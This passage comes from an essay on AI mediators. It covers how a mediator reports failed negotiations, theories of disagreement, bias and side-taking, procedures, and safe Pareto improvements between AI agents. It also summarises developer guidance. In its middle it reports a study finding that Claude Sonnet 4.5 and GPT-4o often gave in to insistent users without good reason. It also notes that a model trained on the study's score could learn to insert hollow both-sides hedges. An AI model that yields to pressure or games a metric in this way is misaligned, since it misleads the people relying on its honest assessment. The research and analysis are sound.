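If a mediator mistakenly announces that no deal is possible, the parties' response can even make that true. Suppose the plaintiff in a $100,000 lawsuit thinks they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the defendant puts it at 50 per cent, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff will take anything above $55,000, and the defendant will pay anything below $65,000. If the mediator wrongly says that no deal exists, each side may spend $10,000 of its trial costs on preparation. A settlement would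 then save each of them only $5,000, so the plaintiff would want more than $65,000, the defendant would pay less than $55,000, and a deal would no longer be possible.

The mediator can answer much of this objection by saying "I have found no deal" instead of "no deal exists". The weaker claim remains true if someone else later finds one, and it gives the parties less reason to give up on each other.

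The weaker wording, that the mediator has found no deal, can also mislead. If the mediator asked only about price, the parties may assume that it asked about other issues too. If the mediator is almost certain that no deal is possible, the wording may give them false hope. The mediator should therefore also say which issues it asked about and how likely it thinks a deal is. For example, it might say that it asked about the price, the moving date and the repairs, and that another session has less than a one in ten chance of producing a deal.

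### Disagreements worth keeping

Some philosophers think open disagreement can be valuable in itself. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask citizens who cannot agree to practise an "economy of moral disagreement". Each side defends its position in the way that rejects as little as possible of what the other believes, and looks for nearby policies that both can support. For example, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate might both support more help for poor mothers without changing their minds about abortion.

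The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe is more suspicious of attempts to narrow a disagreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that politics always involves conflict and that every consensus excludes someone. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She warns that if politicians hide real conflicts behind a consensus, the people they leave out may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies.

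Tessler and colleagues cite both theories in support of group statements that set out what members agree and disagree about. But Gutmann and Thompson's theory suggests testing whether such a statement makes the disagreement as small as it honestly can, while Mouffe's suggests asking who chose how to describe the disagreement. For example, if residents are arguing about building homes in a park and an AI mediator writes that they "disagree about how many homes to build", that description leaves out the residents who want none.

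These arguments are about citizens who must keep living under the same laws. They apply much less to a couple dividing their furniture, who gain nothing from continuing to argue. Both these arguments and Volpe's objection to machines that generate consensus are strongest when a group wants to understand its own views.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, apply a similar idea to conversations between one person and an AI. They want the AI to make clear that a contested view is one among several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a good reason. They call the last of these "repair" and contrast it with giving in to pressure.

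To test this, the researchers wrote 198 scripts in which a user states an opinion and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73.2 per cent of the conversations. Independent annotators judged that it had a good reason for 18.4 per cent of its revisions, that it had simply given in for 49.1 per cent, and that the rest were mixed. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the scripts, moved towards the user in 81.4 per cent and simply gave in for 62.3 per cent of its revisions. Both models did worst on personal matters, such as whether to leave a partner, and best on questions with a factual answer.

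These figures may make the models look worse than they were. In a third of the scripts the user was broadly right, so moving towards their view was not always a mistake, and the annotators counted unclear cases as giving in. Both models are also old. The test still resembles a private meeting with a party who is tired of hearing bad news. A mediator has good reason to change its advice if the seller's rival offer has fallen through, but if it agrees only because the house buyer says "just tell us that $232,500 is fair", it helps to produce a false agreement.

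Someone still has to decide what counts as a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their standard favours people who cite evidence and may undervalue reasons that come from experience or oral tradition. A party who refuses to sell land because their grandparents are buried there has given a reason, even though the mediator learns nothing about the price from it. The researchers also warn against training a model directly on their score, since it might learn to add "some say X, others say Y" to every answer. A mediator trained that way could report disagreements that the parties do not have.

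### Taking a side

A mediator that treats both parties alike can still favour the stronger one. Suppose an employer owes a worker $3,000 in wages and would pay up to $3,200 to avoid going to court. The worker has rent to pay and would accept anything above $1,000. A mediator that proposes the midpoint will suggest $2,100. If the worker had savings and could hold out for $2,500, the midpoint would be $2,850. The worker's poverty costs them $750, although it has nothing to do with what the employer owes.

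Ending the talks also favors one party. If the employer refuses to pay more than $900, no deal suits both sides. The mediator can truthfully report this and stop, but the employer then keeps the money unless the worker can afford to sue. Someone who thinks the mediator should take the worker's side must also assume that the employer's position is wrong, not merely different, and that the mediator can tell.

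Some deals are so bad that a mediator should not help with them even if both sides would sign. The philosopher Avishai Margalit defends this view in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He argues that people should never make a "rotten" compromise, which he defines as one that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime of cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the compromises over slavery in the United States Constitution.

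Margalit deliberately keeps his category narrow. He accepts many unjust compromises for the sake of peace, so a mediator can follow his argument without rejecting every unfair settlement. An agreement to pay $2,100 of the $3,000 is unfair but not rotten. An agreement that lets the employer keep a migrant worker's passport until the worker pays off a debt is much closer to rotten, because it resembles forced labour.

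"Taking a side" covers several acts that need different justifications.

| What the mediator does | Example from the wage dispute | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fact | Points out that the contract sets pay at $20 an hour, not $15 | Reliable evidence, which both sides can challenge |
| Refuses to draft a deal | Will not write terms that let the employer keep the passport | A serious wrong, and an open explanation |
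| Gives an opinion on request | Estimates what a court would award | A request from the parties, and enough knowledge to answer |
| Imposes an outcome | Orders the employer to pay $3,000 | Prior consent or legal authority, which make it an arbitrator |

Correcting a factual mistake is the easiest response to defend, because neither party has a right to a settlement based on the other's mistake. Refusing to draft a deal is harder to defend, because the parties might write the same deal themselves, without anyone to warn the worker. But a refusal leaves them free to go elsewhere, and if the mediator explains the refusal, the worker learns something that may help.

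Giving an opinion requires more care because parties may give it too much weight, and some mediators' codes restrict it for that reason. Imposing an outcome raises the most serious question of legitimacy. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should give people information and options for public decisions but should not choose for them. By that standard, an AI mediator may tell the worker about a free legal clinic but may not decide the claim merely because it is confident of the answer.

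One can reply that the worker never agreed that their poverty should determine the terms. This is a good reason to improve the worker's alternatives to settling, by finding that clinic or asking for part payment now. It is a weaker reason to let the mediator rule on the dispute, because the employer joined the talks on the understanding that the mediator would not.

A further objection applies particularly to AI, because a single system can repeat the same bias in every dispute it handles. Suppose 1,000 human mediators each handle 100 disputes between landlords and tenants, and each mediator's settlements typically lean about $200 towards one side. If these biases are independent and equally likely to favour either side, they will mostly cancel out, leaving an average tilt of about $6 per dispute. A single AI system that leaned $200 towards landlords would move $20 million from tenants to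 landlords over the same 100,000 disputes.

Human mediators may share a bias too, and a developer can find and correct a fault in one system more easily than in 1,000 people. The developer can run each test case twice, changing only which side is the landlord, and compare the results. Some test cases should be written the way real people write. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English, so a test written only in standard English could miss a bias against them.

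### Continuing the search

The case for continuing mediation is strongest when failure would seriously harm people, especially those outside the negotiation. Parents who stop talking may fight over their children for years, and thousands can die if a ceasefire fails. When the potential harm is that serious, even a small chance of success can justify another attempt. People and circumstances also change, so one side may later accept terms it rejects today.

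In Northern Ireland, for example, the British and Irish governments and several local parties agreed at Sunningdale in 1973 that unionists and nationalists would share power. A strike by unionist workers helped bring down the arrangement in May 1974. In 1998 most of the main parties accepted the Good Friday Agreement, which was similar enough for the nationalist politician Seamus Mallon to call it "Sunningdale for slow learners". Between the two agreements, more than 2,000 people died in the conflict.

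A mediator who declared the conflict irreducible in 1974 would have been wrong in the long run. But this doesn't show that more sessions in 1974 would have saved lives, since the parties changed their positions over 24 years of violence, elections and secret contacts. The case is a stronger argument for keeping a way to resume talks than for never pausing them.

Continuing the mediation can also do harm, often more to one party than the other. Suppose a customer owes a small supplier $20,000 and the two are still arguing about it. At 6 per cent interest, the customer gains about $100 from each month of delay. The supplier may need the money to pay staff, and after six months might accept $14,000. The mediator would record an agreement, though it had found no new option and neither side had learned anything about the claim.

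An AI mediator makes this problem worse because it never gets tired. A human mediator eventually wants to stop, which also protects the parties, but software can keep sending proposals at any hour to people who have jobs and children.

Those who favor continuing the talks can reply that a mediator can limit the pressure without ending them. The customer could pay the disputed money into an account that neither side controls, so that delay no longer helps. The mediator could also ask each party privately, at fixed intervals, whether they want to go on, and stop if either says no.

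If a party suddenly lowers a demand, the mediator can ask what has changed, to distinguish repair from giving in. "I didn't know you could pay in instalments" is a good reason to settle, but if the party says "I can't take any more of this", the mediator has reason to offer a break and perhaps a few days in which either side can cancel the agreement.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Many AI mediators will run on general-purpose models, so their behaviour will partly reflect what the developers of those models want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to express as much confidence as it has and no more, and to avoid creating false impressions, even with technically true statements. It also rejects deliberately vague answers that spare people bad news, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest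 rather than dishonestly diplomatic". If a Claude mediator following this guidance thought there was a one in six chance that a deal existed, it would neither announce that there was none nor hide its doubts behind a cheerful suggestion to keep talking.

On contested political questions such as abortion, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to keep its opinions to itself by default, as most professionals do with the public. It should use neutral terms where possible, present several perspectives where there is no consensus, and stay accurate about facts. This permits a mediator to correct a false claim about what a law requires but discourages it from volunteering a view on whether the law is right. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

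Anthropic is cautious about letting Claude act on its own judgment, because Claude may lack context, be deceived, or repeat an error across many conversations. It therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue, ideally before a task begins rather than halfway through. For a mediator, this favours refusing to draft an unjust deal over trying to impose a just one. It also suggests that the mediator should tell the parties at the start what kinds of deal it will refuse.

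Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between the people Claude acts for, called principals, and others whose interests it should only consider. If one spouse opens an account and describes a divorce, that spouse is a user, and therefore a principal, while the other is a third party. An app that calls this "mediation" would mislead them both. The business that runs it should make both spouses users and instruct the model to give them equal standing.

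OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values favour telling the parties where they stand and leaving the decision to them.

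Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were to assume an objective point of view by default and to describe significant perspectives fairly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

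Under OpenAI's chain of command, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within those limits. This ranking can settle a clash between a developer and a user, but a dispute between the parties to a mediation is harder because both are users. If the seller asks the model to persuade the buyer to pay $240,000 and the buyer asks it to persuade the seller to take $225,000, carrying out one request means working against the other.

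The mediator's developer has to resolve this in the instructions it gives the model. A simple rule would be to pass on each party's offers and reasons accurately, and to refuse any request to secretly influence the other party. The developer should then test whether the model follows the rule. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

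### Agreeing on a procedure

Parties who cannot agree on an outcome may still agree on a procedure for reaching one. If both prefer the procedure to having no agreement, that is technically a deal, but it leaves their original disagreement in place. A mediator can therefore propose a procedure without asking either side to admit that it was wrong.

**A vote** suits a group that must act together, but it works less well if the same people always lose. Suppose that on each of ten decisions, 60 households in an association want one thing and 40 want another. Majority voting gives the 60 their way all ten times. Dividing the decisions in proportion to each side's size would let the 40 make four of them. The majority has enough votes to refuse this, but it may accept if it depends on the minority's fees and volunteer work.

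**Taking turns** works for decisions that recur. Divorced parents can alternate Christmases, with a lottery to decide who goes first. It won't help neighbours who disagree about cutting down an old tree, because once the tree is cut down, the neighbour who wanted to keep it can't have a turn.

**Separation** removes the need to decide together. Two siblings who can't agree on how to run a business they own equally could use a buy-sell rule, under which one names a price for half of the business and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If the business is worth $400,000 to each, the first sibling does best to name $200,000, since the second would profit from any other price. But if the second can raise only $120,000, the first can name $130,000, and the second must sell for $70,000 less than the half is worth. The rule favors the sibling with more cash even though it treats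 both alike, so a mediator should check that both can afford to buy before suggesting it.

**A chosen decision-maker** can help when the parties trust the same person, such as a relative, a religious leader or an arbitrator. Each may accept this because neither knows who will win. If one side is sure to lose under a procedure, it will see the choice of procedure as part of the same dispute.

People may accept a bad result more readily if they think the process was fair. Enríquez and colleagues cite research on deliberation to support this, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could aim for this kind of acceptance when a group cannot agree on content. But some questions shouldn't be settled by a given procedure, even a fair one. For example, a majority vote on whether to strip one family of its legal rights would be wrong even if the mediator counted the votes carefully.

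### Fighting at lower cost

If the parties won't accept any procedure for ending the conflict, they may still agree to make it less harmful. Divorcing parents can agree not to argue in front of their children, and armies can agree not to attack hospitals. But a less harmful fight can be more tempting, so such an agreement may lead to more fighting.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this problem for people who let representatives, such as lawyers or AI agents, act for them. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and makes at least one person better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to the representatives' instructions safe if no party can end up worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the representatives would have done. The parties can therefore accept such a change without predicting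 how the conflict would have gone.

Suppose companies A and B dispute $100,000, and each has an AI agent that can either hold firm or give way.

| | B's agent holds firm | B's agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent holds firm | Trial, worth $10,000 to each | A gets $80,000, B gets $20,000 |
| A's agent gives way | A gets $20,000, B gets $80,000 | $50,000 each |

At a trial, each company has an even chance of winning the $100,000 but must pay $40,000 in costs, which leaves an expected $10,000. A mediator suggests replacing the trial with a quick online hearing that has the same odds but costs each company $5,000, which would raise the expected amount to $45,000.

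If the agents simply learn about the hearing, both will always hold firm. Against an opponent that holds firm, an agent now gets $45,000 by holding firm and $20,000 by giving way. Against one that gives way, it gets $80,000 by holding firm and $50,000 by giving way. Two agents that would previously have split the money now go to a hearing, and each company ends up $5,000 worse off. So making the fight cheaper is not a safe improvement by itself.

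In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, the companies tell their agents to bargain as if the old costs still applied, treating a hearing as worth only $10,000. The agents then hold firm or give way exactly as they would have before. The result changes only when both hold firm, in which case each company gets $45,000 instead of $10,000, so neither company can lose from the change. If each agent would hold firm three-quarters of the time, independently of the other, each company's average result rises from $27,500 to about $47,200.

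The method needs representatives that reliably follow such an instruction, and each company must be able to check the other's representatives. It may suit software better than human lawyers, who would know what the hearing really cost and might behave accordingly. It also assumes that the companies would have chosen the same agents whatever they expected the hearing to cost. A company that expects a cheap hearing might deploy a more stubborn agent from the start, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

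A mediator could propose such an arrangement without judging the merits or learning either side's limit. It would be useful in a lawsuit, a strike or a custody battle, where the parties will otherwise go on harming each other. It would not help the house buyer and seller, who can walk away.
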